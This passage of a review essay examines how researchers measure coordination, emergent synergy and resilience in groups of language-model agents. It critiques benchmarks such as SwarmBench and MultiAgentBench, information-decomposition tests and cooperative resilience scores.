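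### Local sight and short messages

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, took away most of the information that agents normally use to coordinate. In their SwarmBench benchmark, each agent sees only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it and receives a record of its last five rounds. It can send messages of up to 120 characters, which reach only nearby agents and do not identify the sender. The five tasks are surrounding a fast-moving prey, switching lights on and off in unison, carrying food to a nest, forming a shape, and pushing a heavy obstacle through an exit.

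The researchers tested 13 models, with five runs per model and task. Besides the task score, they computed about a dozen measures of group dynamics directly from the trace, without a judge. Some describe the messages, such as their length, their similarity in meaning and the share of characters that are digits, which may indicate that agents are sharing coordinates. Others describe movement, such as the distance that agents cover, the entropy of their directions and how often one agent pushes another forward. Polarisation measures how far the agents move in the same direction:

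$$P_t = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{v}_{i} \right\rVert,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is an arrow one square long in the direction of agent $i$'s move, or zero if the agent stays put. If every agent moves up, polarisation is 1. If four agents close in on a prey from four sides, the arrows cancel and it is 0, although this is exactly what the agents should be doing. Four agents that wander off in four different directions also get 0. The entropy of their directions is the same in both cases too, so neither measure can separate an encirclement from aimless walking.

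Ruan and colleagues conclude that the task score is strongly related to physical measures and less so to the content of messages, but their results for individual tasks are more mixed. Distance moved correlated most strongly with the score in the food task, as did pushes between agents in the shape and obstacle tasks. In the prey task, however, the strongest correlation was with the share of digits in messages, and in the lights task it was with average message length.

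Some of the physical correlations are almost built into the tasks, since agents cannot deliver food without walking or shift a heavy obstacle without pushing together. The obstacle task also provides very little data. Only two of the 13 models had an average score above zero, and the published averages and standard deviations imply that each scored in just one of its five runs. If the researchers calculated the correlation from these runs, it depends on two successes in 65 attempts. In the other tasks, a correlation could reflect general ability, because a model that is good at catching prey may also tend to write down coordinates.

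Ruan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict an agent's next action from what it saw and the messages it received. In several tasks, scrambling the messages reduced the classifier's accuracy more than scrambling the view did. The researchers infer that messages strongly influence individual choices but have limited value for the group. However, they embedded both kinds of input with a model designed for sentences, which probably represents a message much better than a grid of symbols. Running the same games with messages blocked would be a more direct test. Information-based tests for dependence between agents' behaviour are another option.

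### Fluent talk and silent teamwork

Language models can easily write messages that sound like good teamwork. In an example Ruan and colleagues published from the obstacle task, agents gather below the obstacle, exchange exact coordinates and announce that they are ready to push it left. One message confirms that the joint push is under way. But an agent can push an object left only from its right side, so the plan could not work from where they were. A judge that read only these messages might well grade them highly, since they are brief, specific and cooperative.

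In the Minecraft setting of *MultiAgentBench*, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score, 75 out of 100, but its task score was 0.21 out of 100. Zhu and colleagues found that fewer than half of the commands it issued could be executed. The coordination score may be a fair assessment of the agents' plans and messages, but the agents are not much use to their partners if they cannot do what they say they will.

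In the coding tasks, the ranking of the five models by coordination score is the exact reverse of their ranking by task score. Zhu and colleagues call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score because, they write, the same model comes first on both in three settings. Their published numbers show this in only two of the six settings, bargaining and Werewolf. The two scores don't have to match closely, since a coordination score that always matched the task score would add nothing. But Zhu and colleagues then need other evidence that the score measures coordination, and the comparison with people in Werewolf is not enough.

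Even a human reader can find it hard to decide whether a conversation shows good teamwork. Zhu and colleagues present a discussion between two research agents as an example of good communication, but in the accompanying description they criticise the agents for repeatedly sending nearly the same messages. This may be an editing mistake, but both assessments are defensible, because the agents add ideas and also use many words to agree with each other.

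Agents can talk more about their partner without working better together. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* asked agents to predict what their partner would do. The rate at which agents mentioned their partner rose from 12–32% to 51–78%, while their success rates fell by 0.6 to 6.2 percentage points.

Silent coordination causes the opposite problem. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses an open version of the Collab-Overcooked kitchen in which both agents can reach everything but cannot address each other. Agents deliver the dish in almost every episode, so the study compares methods by how many dishes they deliver in 50 steps. On Zhu and colleagues' scale, these agents would score 0 for communication, so even perfect planning would give them a coordination score of only 50. The rate of ignored requests would be undefined, because there are no requests. *Great Minds Think Alike* introduces a method for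 aligning agents' decisions without explicit messages, so a team that used it to coordinate better would still get no credit for communication.

Silence can also mean that coordination has broken down. In one Minecraft run from *MultiAgentBench*, two agents repeatedly offered each other help with the same job in almost identical sentences, then sent no messages for the rest of the run. To tell such a team from one that no longer needs to talk, researchers have to look at what the agents do. They can measure redundant work, collisions and time saved compared with a single agent without using any messages.

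## Testing whether the group is more than its parts

Information theory can be used to test whether a group has any property that its members lack, by calculating whether the behaviour of the whole group predicts something that no single member's behaviour predicts. Trace-based scores of coordination don't test this. The calculation needs only a record of what the agents did, so it also works for teams that never exchange a message.

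### Information from one agent and from two

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once $X$ is known. Suppose a simulated café is open on half of all days, at random. Before looking, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about it. If one agent goes to the café exactly when it is open, watching that agent provides 1 bit of information. Watching an agent that wanders around at random provides 0 bits.

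The total information two agents provide can hide whether they duplicate each other or are informative only in combination. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two letters. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is any use alone. If both contain the same message in plain text, either is enough. The two letters together provide the same amount of information in both cases.

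In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a way to separate such cases, called partial information decomposition. It splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}.$$

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information, or synergy, only from both together. One source alone provides its unique information plus the redundant information, so $I(X_1;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1$.

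The standard example of pure synergy is the exclusive-or. Two agents each toss a fair coin to choose between the market and the library, and the outcome is whether they go to different places.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | In different places? |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Market | No |
| Market | Library | Yes |
| Library | Market | Yes |
| Library | Library | No |

An observer who sees only that agent 1 is at the market still has an even chance of guessing the outcome, so agent 1 alone provides 0 bits, and so does agent 2. An observer who sees both agents knows the outcome, which is 1 bit. None of this information is redundant or unique, so the whole bit is synergy.

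These agents ignored each other. The synergy comes from how the outcome is defined, so finding synergy is not enough to show that agents interacted.

### Predicting the next step

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, applied the decomposition to systems that change over time. Roughly, they call a feature of a system emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no single part predicts. One of their examples amounts to a row of switches that reset at random at every step, except that the number of "on" switches tends to stay even or stay odd. No single switch predicts anything about the next step, but the parity of the whole row predicts the next parity.

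They also proved that a system has such a feature exactly when its parts carry synergy about their joint future. So researchers can, in principle, test for emergence without defining a goal or knowing which feature to look for.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this theory into three tests for groups of language-model agents. Let $X_{i,t}$ be the action of agent $i$ at time $t$, and let $\ell$ be the number of steps ahead, which is 1 in the main analysis. The first test calculates the synergy between two agents about what both will do next:

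$$\mathrm{Syn}_{ij} = I(X_{i,t},X_{j,t};\,T_{ij}) - \mathrm{Un}_i - \mathrm{Un}_j - \mathrm{Red}_{ij}, \qquad T_{ij} = (X_{i,t+\ell},\,X_{j,t+\ell}).$$

The group's score is the median over all pairs of agents. Ten agents make 45 pairs. Three agents that coordinate closely with one another make up only three of those pairs, so they could leave the median unchanged. The test also misses synergy that needs three or more agents. For example, whether an odd or even number of switches in a long row are on depends on every switch, so looking at pairs doesn't reveal it.

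The second test uses a macro variable $V$, and compares how well it predicts its own next value with how well the agents predict that value separately:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+\ell}) - \big[\,I(X_{1,t};V_{t+\ell}) + \dots + I(X_{n,t};V_{t+\ell})\,\big].$$

A positive score means that the whole predicts more than the sum of the parts' predictions. The third test measures how much a triplet of agents adds to the best pair within it:

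$$G_3 = I_3 - \max(I_{12}, I_{13}, I_{23}).$$

Here $I_3$ is the information that all three agents together provide about the next value of $V$, and $I_{12}$ is the information from agents 1 and 2. A positive $G_3$ shows that no pair provides as much information as all three agents, but it doesn't prove synergy. If each agent provides a different one-bit fact about the outcome, the triplet provides 3 bits and the best pair provides 2, so $G_3$ is 1 even though all the information is unique.

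### Ten identical agents

The second test can give a very negative score to a group that is perfectly coordinated. Suppose ten agents all choose "high" or all choose "low", with equal probability, and repeat that choice at the next step. The group's current choice provides 1 bit of information about its next choice, but so does each agent's current choice. The score is $1 - 10 = -9$, because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times.

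A score of zero would be fair here, since watching all ten agents is no better than watching one. Repeated subtraction can also hide real synergy, which is a more serious problem. Suppose each agent also has a private switch, and the parity of the ten switches carries over from step to step as in the earlier example. The whole predicts 2 bits about its future, one of them synergistic, but the score is still negative, at $2 - 10 = -8$. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat a positive score as sufficient evidence of emergence and a negative one as inconclusive.

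In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026), Sas, Rosas and colleagues correct for this by adding the repeated information back. The simplest correction adds $n-1$ times the information that all $n$ parts share. In the two examples the correction is 9 bits, which brings the scores to their correct values of 0 and 1.

One test of the correction used ten simulated birds, with the centre of the flock as the macro variable. When the birds did not avoid each other and circled in a tight group, the correction raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. For ten real fish in a tank, it raised the average score from −0.01 to 0.98. Whether these groups counted as emergent therefore depended on the correction.

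The fully corrected score ranked the tightly circling birds above a looser flock that the original score had ranked first. Sas and colleagues describe the tight flock as emergence driven by redundancy. Their definition of redundancy helps explain the ranking, because it makes the fully corrected score equal to how well the whole predicts minus how well the best single part predicts. The centre of a flock averages out the irregular movements of individual birds, so it can predict its own path better than any one bird can, even if the birds all move in much the same way.

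### Two shuffles

Riedl compares each score with null models made by shuffling the data in two ways. The first shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round. Suppose agent A guesses 30 and agent B guesses 10, and in the next round they guess 28 and 12. After shuffling, A may have 30 followed by 12. The total for each round is unchanged, but A is no longer consistently the high guesser. If the real data score higher than the shuffled data, the score depends on which agent made which guess, not just on the group's totals.

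The second shuffle breaks the timing, but Riedl describes it in two different ways. In the main text, it shifts the agents' histories in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's habits but destroys the alignment between agents. A score above this null model cannot be due to the agents' separate habits. In the appendix, it cuts the run into short blocks of rounds and reorders the blocks for all agents together. This keeps the agents' guesses aligned within each round but destroys much of each agent's own sequence. A score above this null model shows that the order of the rounds matters, but separate habits could still explain the score.

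The difference matters because the first test can mistake habits for synergy. For example, two agents that never interact might each choose "high" or "low" at random at the start of each of many short runs, then keep repeating that choice. Each agent provides 1 bit about their joint future, and together they provide 2, so there should be no synergy. But Riedl's main analysis uses Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, which compares only how much information each source provides. As Liardi and colleagues explain, this definition counts two independent bits as 1 bit of redundancy when the target consists of both. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining bit is counted as synergy.

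Shifting the agents' histories would expose this false synergy, because the shifted data would contain as much of it as the real data. Reordering blocks would remove some of it from the null model, so the real data would appear to have unusually high synergy. Riedl also removes each agent's linear trend, but this does not remove a habit of repeating or alternating. A further check subtracts the behaviour of simple agents that follow a fixed search rule. This is more useful here because those agents respond to feedback without coordinating.

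### Rival definitions of redundancy

Other definitions avoid this false synergy but have different drawbacks. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on the best one. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that no definition can combine three properties of ordinary mutual information: no part is negative, information about a two-part target can be added up one part at a time, and relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. A further problem arises with three or more sources, where *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems with identical parts but different total information.

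In practice, Sas and colleagues note, the definitions tend to give qualitatively similar results. Riedl repeats some analyses with a second definition, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions. It is a weak check on the first test because it has the same flaw with independent agents. Riedl also calls it conservative, on the grounds that it overestimates redundancy and so makes estimates of synergy more cautious. But rearranging the decomposition gives

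$$\mathrm{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + \mathrm{Red},$$

so a higher estimate of redundancy means a higher estimate of synergy. The comparison with shuffled data may cancel some of the increase, but the definition itself is generous to synergy.

### A guessing game for ten agents

Riedl tested groups on a game that people can solve by taking on different roles. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, and they don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

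Identical agents usually get stuck. If the target is 237 and all ten agents search by halving the range, they end up alternating between 23 and 24, for totals of 230 and 240. They can reach 237 if seven of them guess 24 and three guess 23, but nobody tells them which three should guess 23.

The main experiment used GPT-4.1, with 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and told agents to start by halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also had a personal description, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the ability to reason about other minds.

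The macro variable was the group's error, meaning the total minus the target. To keep the calculations manageable, Riedl reduced each agent's guess and the group's error to two levels, high and low.

The second test, which compares the whole with its parts, reached $p < 0.05$ in only about 3.5% of individual groups, below the roughly 5% expected by chance. Combining the evidence from all groups nevertheless gave $p < 10^{-16}$. Both results can be true if most groups scored slightly above their shuffled versions and hardly any scored far above. The test may have detected a small tendency across hundreds of groups, but an operator could not use it to determine whether a particular group has that tendency.

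In the first test, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups showed significant synergy. The result changed when Riedl used three levels instead of two and tried different baselines. The table gives the $p$-values from these checks for synergy above that in the shuffled data.

| What Riedl removed first (three levels) | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
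| Each agent's linear trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Behaviour of simple search agents | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Synergy appears in every condition except theory of mind with one baseline, and only in the theory-of-mind condition with the other. Riedl prefers the second baseline because it removes behaviour that needs no coordination. That is a good reason, but the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline, so it needs confirmation from another experiment.

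Triplets of agents predicted the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind condition, where coordination was clearest. Even there, $G_3$ was around zero, so by this measure the third agent added nothing to what the best pair predicted. Riedl concludes that these groups were stable because pairs of agents were aligned, and describes their collective state as "informationally redundant".

Agents in the theory-of-mind condition also differed more consistently from one another, with some tending to guess higher and others lower. Riedl interprets this as role specialisation. But the agents had been prompted to consider whether others were guessing high or low, and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group. The idea of complementary roles therefore came from the researcher, although the agents still had to work out who would do what.

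### Synergy, redundancy and success

For GPT-4.1, the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Riedl therefore looked for a link between synergy and success across individual groups. Unsuccessful games last longer, which gives agents more time to develop complicated patterns, so the analysis used only the first ten rounds. This excluded the roughly 23% of groups that had finished by then, and Riedl reweighted the remaining groups to compensate.

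The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success (coefficient 0.24, $p = 0.014$), though neither did on its own. Since $e^{0.24} \approx 1.27$, a one-unit increase in redundancy multiplied the effect of synergy on the odds of success by 1.27, and a one-unit increase in synergy did the same to the effect of redundancy.

Riedl's explanation is that a group needs both a shared aim and complementary contributions. This fits the game well, because to reach 237 all ten agents need to choose numbers close to 23 or 24, but they can't all choose the same one. But the evidence is only one moderately significant coefficient from one game. Riedl did not set synergy or redundancy directly, so something else that helps groups succeed might also have affected both. A separate analysis of whether the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by increasing synergy was inconclusive ($p = 0.053$).

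Riedl repeated the game with four other models. The last column below combines the evidence from the second test across all groups.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, theory of mind | Whole against parts ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

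Gemini had the highest success rate in every condition but no significant result in the combined test. A different analysis of the same scores did find emergence in two of Gemini's three conditions. The smallest Llama model usually failed the game, but its groups passed the combined version of the pairwise test. These results don't support using either test as a general indicator of how well a group performs.

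Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes kept reasoning without stopping. After finding that 8 was too low and 9 too high, an agent would reread the instructions to look for a number between them. It did not account for the other agents' guesses having changed too. Riedl had to add an instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. The reasoning traces explain this failure much better than a synergy score could.

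### Short records

Estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high. If two fair coins are each tossed twice, there is a one-in-four chance that both land once on heads and once on tails. One coin's results then appear to predict the other's perfectly, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits even though the coins are unrelated.

Riedl's pairwise test has four possible combinations of current actions and four of next actions, or 16 combinations in all. Ten rounds provide only nine transitions, so at least seven of the 16 must be empty. Riedl therefore reduced the data to two levels, despite losing the difference between a guess of 24 and one of 50. Riedl also corrected for the small sample and subtracted the median score of the shuffled data.

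Subtracting the shuffled versions' typical score changes what a positive score means. If a group scores −0.3 in the second test and its shuffled versions typically score −0.4, its corrected score is 0.1. The order of events made a difference, but the parts still predict more in total than the whole does. Rosas and colleagues proved that a positive score is sufficient for emergence, but their proof applies to the true score, without subtracting a null model.

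### Choosing the macro variable

The group's error is a natural macro variable for the guessing game, but the game helps make it predictable. After every round, the program tells all ten agents whether the error was positive or negative, and they respond. If the agents reacted to this announcement independently, each by a different random amount, the total might be easier to predict from its own past than from any one agent's guess. The simple search agents are a good control for the announcement, but they don't show what independent random responses would produce because they follow a fixed rule.

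In an open-ended world, there are many more macro variables to choose from. A researcher studying Emergence World might choose the total number of crimes so far. This total would predict its own next value very well because it carries over, while one agent's latest action would be little help in predicting it. The second test would then give a high score even if the agents never interacted. Rosas and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that the macro variable add nothing to the prediction once the full current state of the parts is known. A running total fails this condition if the record of the parts includes only their latest actions.

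The result also depends on what the test counts as a part. A language-model agent's latest guess is only a small part of its state, which also includes its memories and a long prompt. If the test measures only the guesses, information that seems to belong to the group may be in an agent's memory.

### The cost for large groups

A full decomposition quickly becomes impossible as groups grow. According to Matthias and colleagues, the number of parts is a Dedekind number minus two. This gives 4 parts for two agents, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six.

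The second test avoids this because it needs only one calculation per agent and one for the whole. *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of the approach, adds that such tests do not depend on a definition of redundancy. But the test can subtract the same shared information again for each additional agent, so it becomes less likely to detect emergence in large groups of similar agents. The correction by Sas and colleagues reduces this problem but requires a definition of redundancy.

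Testing small subsets also has limits. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triplets. Researchers could test a sample of these, but they might miss a small group of agents that work together closely. They would still miss any synergy that involves more agents than the subsets contain.

### Must emergence concern a task?

Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose making this approach the standard for AI research in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims. Under their proposal, a system's behaviour is emergent "only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes".

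The proposal makes claims of emergence testable and distinguishes agents that complement each other from agents that merely copy each other. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not determine which parts, target, timescale or definition of redundancy to use, and they ask researchers to report these choices and try alternatives.

The words "only if" make synergy a necessary condition. The two coin-tossing agents show that it is not sufficient. If their task were to end up in different places, they would have a full bit of synergy about a task-relevant outcome without having interacted. Yet when Riedl and Rosas discuss teams of humans and AI systems, they write that their criterion requires only positive synergy, as if that were also sufficient.

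The criterion's reference to tasks is a bigger problem for open-ended simulations. In Emergence World, several agents spent days preparing to welcome Lux, a resident who did not exist. Nobody had defined an outcome relevant to this behaviour. A researcher could define one afterwards, such as the number of welcome protocols adopted, but with enough candidate outcomes it would be easy to find one that happened to show synergy. Researchers cannot apply the criterion without a defined outcome, so testing for emergence this way depends on advance planning as much as a task score does.

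Rosas and colleagues' original theory doesn't have this restriction, because its target is the system's own future. Riedl's pairwise test also works without a task. Dropping "task-relevant" would therefore remove the problem with Lux while keeping most of the proposal.

A shared convention is a standard example of emergence, but a test of the settled population would still find no synergy. In the naming game with the letters F and J, 24 populations settled on one letter and 16 on the other, which leaves about 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the result of a run. Once a population has settled, any one agent reveals the result, so all of that information is redundant. With Q and M, every run ended the same way, so there was no information to decompose.

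Riedl and Rosas could reply that researchers should test the population while the convention is forming, when the winning convention may depend on a combination of choices that can't be seen in any single agent. That test would be worth trying. They could also accept the result and reserve "emergence" for groups whose members contribute different things. That definition would be consistent, but it would exclude much of what simulation researchers study, including conformity and the spread of a false belief through a whole population.

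Even without a task, a researcher has to decide how to turn the trace into variables. The guessing game produces a number for each agent in each round, but a simulated town produces pages of text. Testing the preparations for Lux would require a variable that records whether each agent was taking part, and nobody would think to create it before noticing that the agents were expecting Lux.

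## Measuring how a simulated society withstands and recovers from shocks

Resilience is how well a group keeps or regains a stated good after a disturbance. To measure it, a researcher must choose a macro variable, as in the tests for synergy, and then introduce a disturbance. According to Akkil and colleagues, Emergence World was built with such tests in mind and can simulate a sudden shortage, an infrastructure failure or an agent that turns on the others.

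In ecology, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) argued in *From Metaphor to Measurement* that to assess a system's resilience, researchers must specify which state of the system and which disturbance they mean. A lake near farmland, for example, can settle into a clear state or a murky one full of algae, and either state can be resilient. In a simulation, researchers must also choose a baseline to compare the disturbed group with.

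### Which good, which disturbance and which baseline

Changing which outcome counts as good can reverse a result. In TerraLingua, populations lived longest when agents could not read each other's artefacts, but their lineages were shallow. These populations would score well on survival but badly on whether their culture lasts.

Which agents cope better can also depend on the disturbance. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) compared groups of small neural networks, trained by trial and error, with groups of GPT-4 agents. Both played Commons Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples from shared trees. The chance that apples grow back depends on how many remain, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears. The small networks generally coped better when apples suddenly vanished, while the GPT-4 agents generally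 coped better when two greedy bots temporarily joined the game.

Measuring a shock's effect requires an estimate of how the society would have fared without it. The Grok population in Emergence World died out within about four days without any planned shock. If someone had cut off its supplies on day three and compared the outcome with day one, the shock would have appeared to cause a decline that was already under way. Comparing the shocked run with an undisturbed one avoids this mistake, but two runs of the same world can differ a lot by chance.

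A copy of the same run is a better baseline. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, simulate a market in which agents set prices. They save the market partway through, copy it along with every agent's history, force one firm in the copy to cut its price, and let both versions continue with the same random seeds. Two copies can drift apart even without the forced price cut. Unchanged copies agreed in 94–98% of model calls when the researchers served the model themselves, but in only 23–45% when they used OpenAI's interface. The drift between unchanged copies can serve as a null model, because a shock's effect is detectable only if it exceeds that drift.

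Even a perfect copy does not show what the group could have achieved after the shock. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that research on shared resources has not settled which benchmark should define a departure from sustainable use, and calculates whether sustainable use is still feasible. This calculation matters after a permanent loss, because if a lake that fed five agents can now feed only four, losing one agent does not mean that the group responded badly.

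Resilience also differs from robustness and stability. A disturbance hardly affects a robust group, whereas a resilient group may lose a great deal and then regain it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) measures robustness. Adding noise reduced cooperation by an average of about 6 percentage points for Claude 4.6 and about 15 for GPT-5.4 Mini, but these figures don't show whether cooperation would return once the noise stopped. Stability means only that something stays the same, which can be true even after a collapse, such as when all of a town's residents have died.

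Carpenter and colleagues explain that ecologists use "resilience" in two ways. Some measure how large a disturbance a system can tolerate before it changes into a different state, and others measure how quickly it returns to normal. The two measures can give different results. For example, a simulated town might rebuild within a day after every small fire but never recover from a large one.

### The cooperative resilience score

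Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2024) also propose a score for groups of agents. The researcher chooses several indicators of the group's welfare, each defined so that higher values are better. Each indicator has a curve $P(t)$ from the disturbed run and a reference curve $R(t)$ from an undisturbed run, which need not represent ideal behaviour.

The researcher then marks the time of the shock, $t_d$, the time of the lowest point after it, $t_f$, and the end of the recovery period, $t_r$, which is typically the end of the run. The failure phase lasts $\Delta t_f = t_f - t_d$ steps and the recovery phase $\Delta t_r = t_r - t_f$. In each phase, the area under the disturbed curve is compared with the area under the reference curve:

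$$F = \frac{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} R(t)\,dt}, \qquad G = \frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} R(t)\,dt}.$$

A value of 1 means that the group did as well as it would have without the shock. The score for the indicator weights each phase by its length and counts the time before the shock as 1:

$$\rho = \frac{t_d + F\,\Delta t_f + G\,\Delta t_r}{t_d + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}.$$

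Suppose a run has 20 undisturbed steps, then 10 steps at 0.6 of the baseline and 30 steps at 0.9. The score is $(20 + 6 + 27)/60 \approx 0.88$.

Two later papers, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), print a different formula. They define $F$ as the integral of $P/R$ over the failure phase, which already grows with the length of the phase, and then multiply it by that length again. With the phases in the example, a run that matched its baseline exactly would have $F = 10$ and $G = 30$, and would score $(20 + 100 + 900)/60 = 17$. The 2025 paper states that such a run scores 1, and it treats scores above 0.79 as high in runs of 1,000 steps, where the printed formula could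 give hundreds, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula. If it were also in the calculations, it would matter more in the 2026 paper, which ranks runs by their scores and uses the ranking to derive rewards for training new agents.

If the baseline is constant, even the correct formula only averages the group's relative level over the whole run, because $F\,\Delta t_f$ and $G\,\Delta t_r$ add up that level at every step after the shock. Dividing those steps into failure and recovery therefore doesn't affect the score. Thirty steps at 0.9 followed by ten at 0.6 also score 0.88, although that group is doing worse at the end. A group that declines steadily from its normal level to nothing over the last 40 steps scores 0.67.

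The score also depends on when the shock occurs. If the group in the first example had 60 undisturbed steps before the shock instead of 20, the same response would score 0.93. Researchers could avoid this by leaving out the time before the shock, and they should report the lowest and final levels alongside the score.

For runs with several shocks, the 2024 paper combines the scores $J_1$ and $J_2$ from successive shocks as

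$$\frac{J_1 + J_2}{2}\,\big(1 + J_2 - J_1\big),$$

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A group that scores 0.5 and then 0.7 gets 0.72, while one that scores 0.7 and then 0.5 gets 0.48. The bonus is meant to reward groups that learn from earlier shocks, but it can also magnify chance differences. The neural networks scored higher with three mild losses of apples than with two, which the researchers attribute to improved tolerance. But these agents had learned the game before the test, and the results come from five runs per scenario, so chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

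The last step combines the scores for the $K$ indicators with a harmonic mean:

$$\rho_{\text{total}} = \frac{K}{1/\rho_1 + 1/\rho_2 + \dots + 1/\rho_K}.$$

With a harmonic mean, high scores compensate less for a low one than they do with an ordinary average. If three indicators score 1 and the fourth scores 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.8 but the harmonic mean is 0.5.

### People and GPT-4 agents in the same orchard

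The 2025 study used this score to compare people with GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest. The orchard had six trees and up to 64 apples, and a bot that harvested without restraint was present throughout. The nine scenarios had one, two or three shocks, in which every apple on a tree with more than one apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing.

Only some groups could communicate. In those groups, people sent short voice messages, and GPT-4 agents wrote up to 50 words at a time. The four indicators were the number of apples, the number of surviving trees, how equally the players shared the harvest, and satiation, which reflects how long players waited between apples.

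People scored higher than GPT-4 agents overall. Their scores stayed high as shocks became more severe, and communication improved them only modestly. GPT-4 agents that could not communicate did much worse as the scenarios got harder. Agents that could communicate coped with several intermediate scenarios and mainly failed when shocks were both frequent and severe.

Everyone played the scenarios in the same order, from mildest to harshest, so players had the most practice when they faced the worst shocks. This makes it hard to separate the effect of severity from the effect of learning. The GPT-4 agents could also learn, since they answered 20 questions after each scenario and carried the lessons into later ones.

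The baseline causes a bigger problem. The four kinds of group behaved differently even without shocks, so Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used one shared baseline for all of them. For each indicator, they took each kind of group's median level over time, then the median of those four numbers. Suppose this gives a baseline of 30 apples. A group that normally has 50 apples and drops to 36 after a shock would be at 1.2 times the baseline, while a group that normally has 15 and loses none would be at 0.5. The shared baseline makes the groups comparable, but the score then partly measures how well they manage the orchard when there is no shock.

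That probably explains some of the gap between people and GPT-4. The two had similar levels of satiation and equality, but people left more apples and trees. GPT-4 agents tended to use up everything by the end, and the researchers excluded them from a 1,000-step test with slower regrowth because their orchards collapsed before step 250. People kept about 60% of the trees in that test. The study is good evidence that people managed the orchard better, but weaker evidence that they recovered better from shocks.

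### Newer models and a shrinking lake

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence about current agents. Newer models have been through related tests, but without a human comparison. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a fishery shared by five agents for 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round. After each harvest, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity.

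A lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 units per round, more than the 35 the agents need. In the harsher versions, capacity gradually falls either to 65, which supplies 32.5 units, or to 56, which supplies 28, enough for only four agents. In some runs, agents can also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

| Final capacity of the lake | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
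|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 65 | 5% | 5% |
| 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

These are the percentages of the 40 runs per condition that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving. Newer models evidently still have serious trouble with a shrinking resource. Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons ($p = 0.21$). Because the lake never recovers, the experiment tests whether agents can adapt to a permanent loss rather than whether they can return to normal.

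The ranking of models also depends on the test. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) varied the share of agents with selfish strategies. In a public goods game, groups of Gemini agents maintained good welfare even when every strategy was selfish, while welfare among Claude and GPT agents collapsed once the share of cooperative strategies fell to around 40%. In another comparison, Claude was the most robust and Gemini needed the largest share of cooperative strategies. Like the noise test, this test measures robustness, since it compares groups with different members instead of following one group through a shock.

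### Population size and human values

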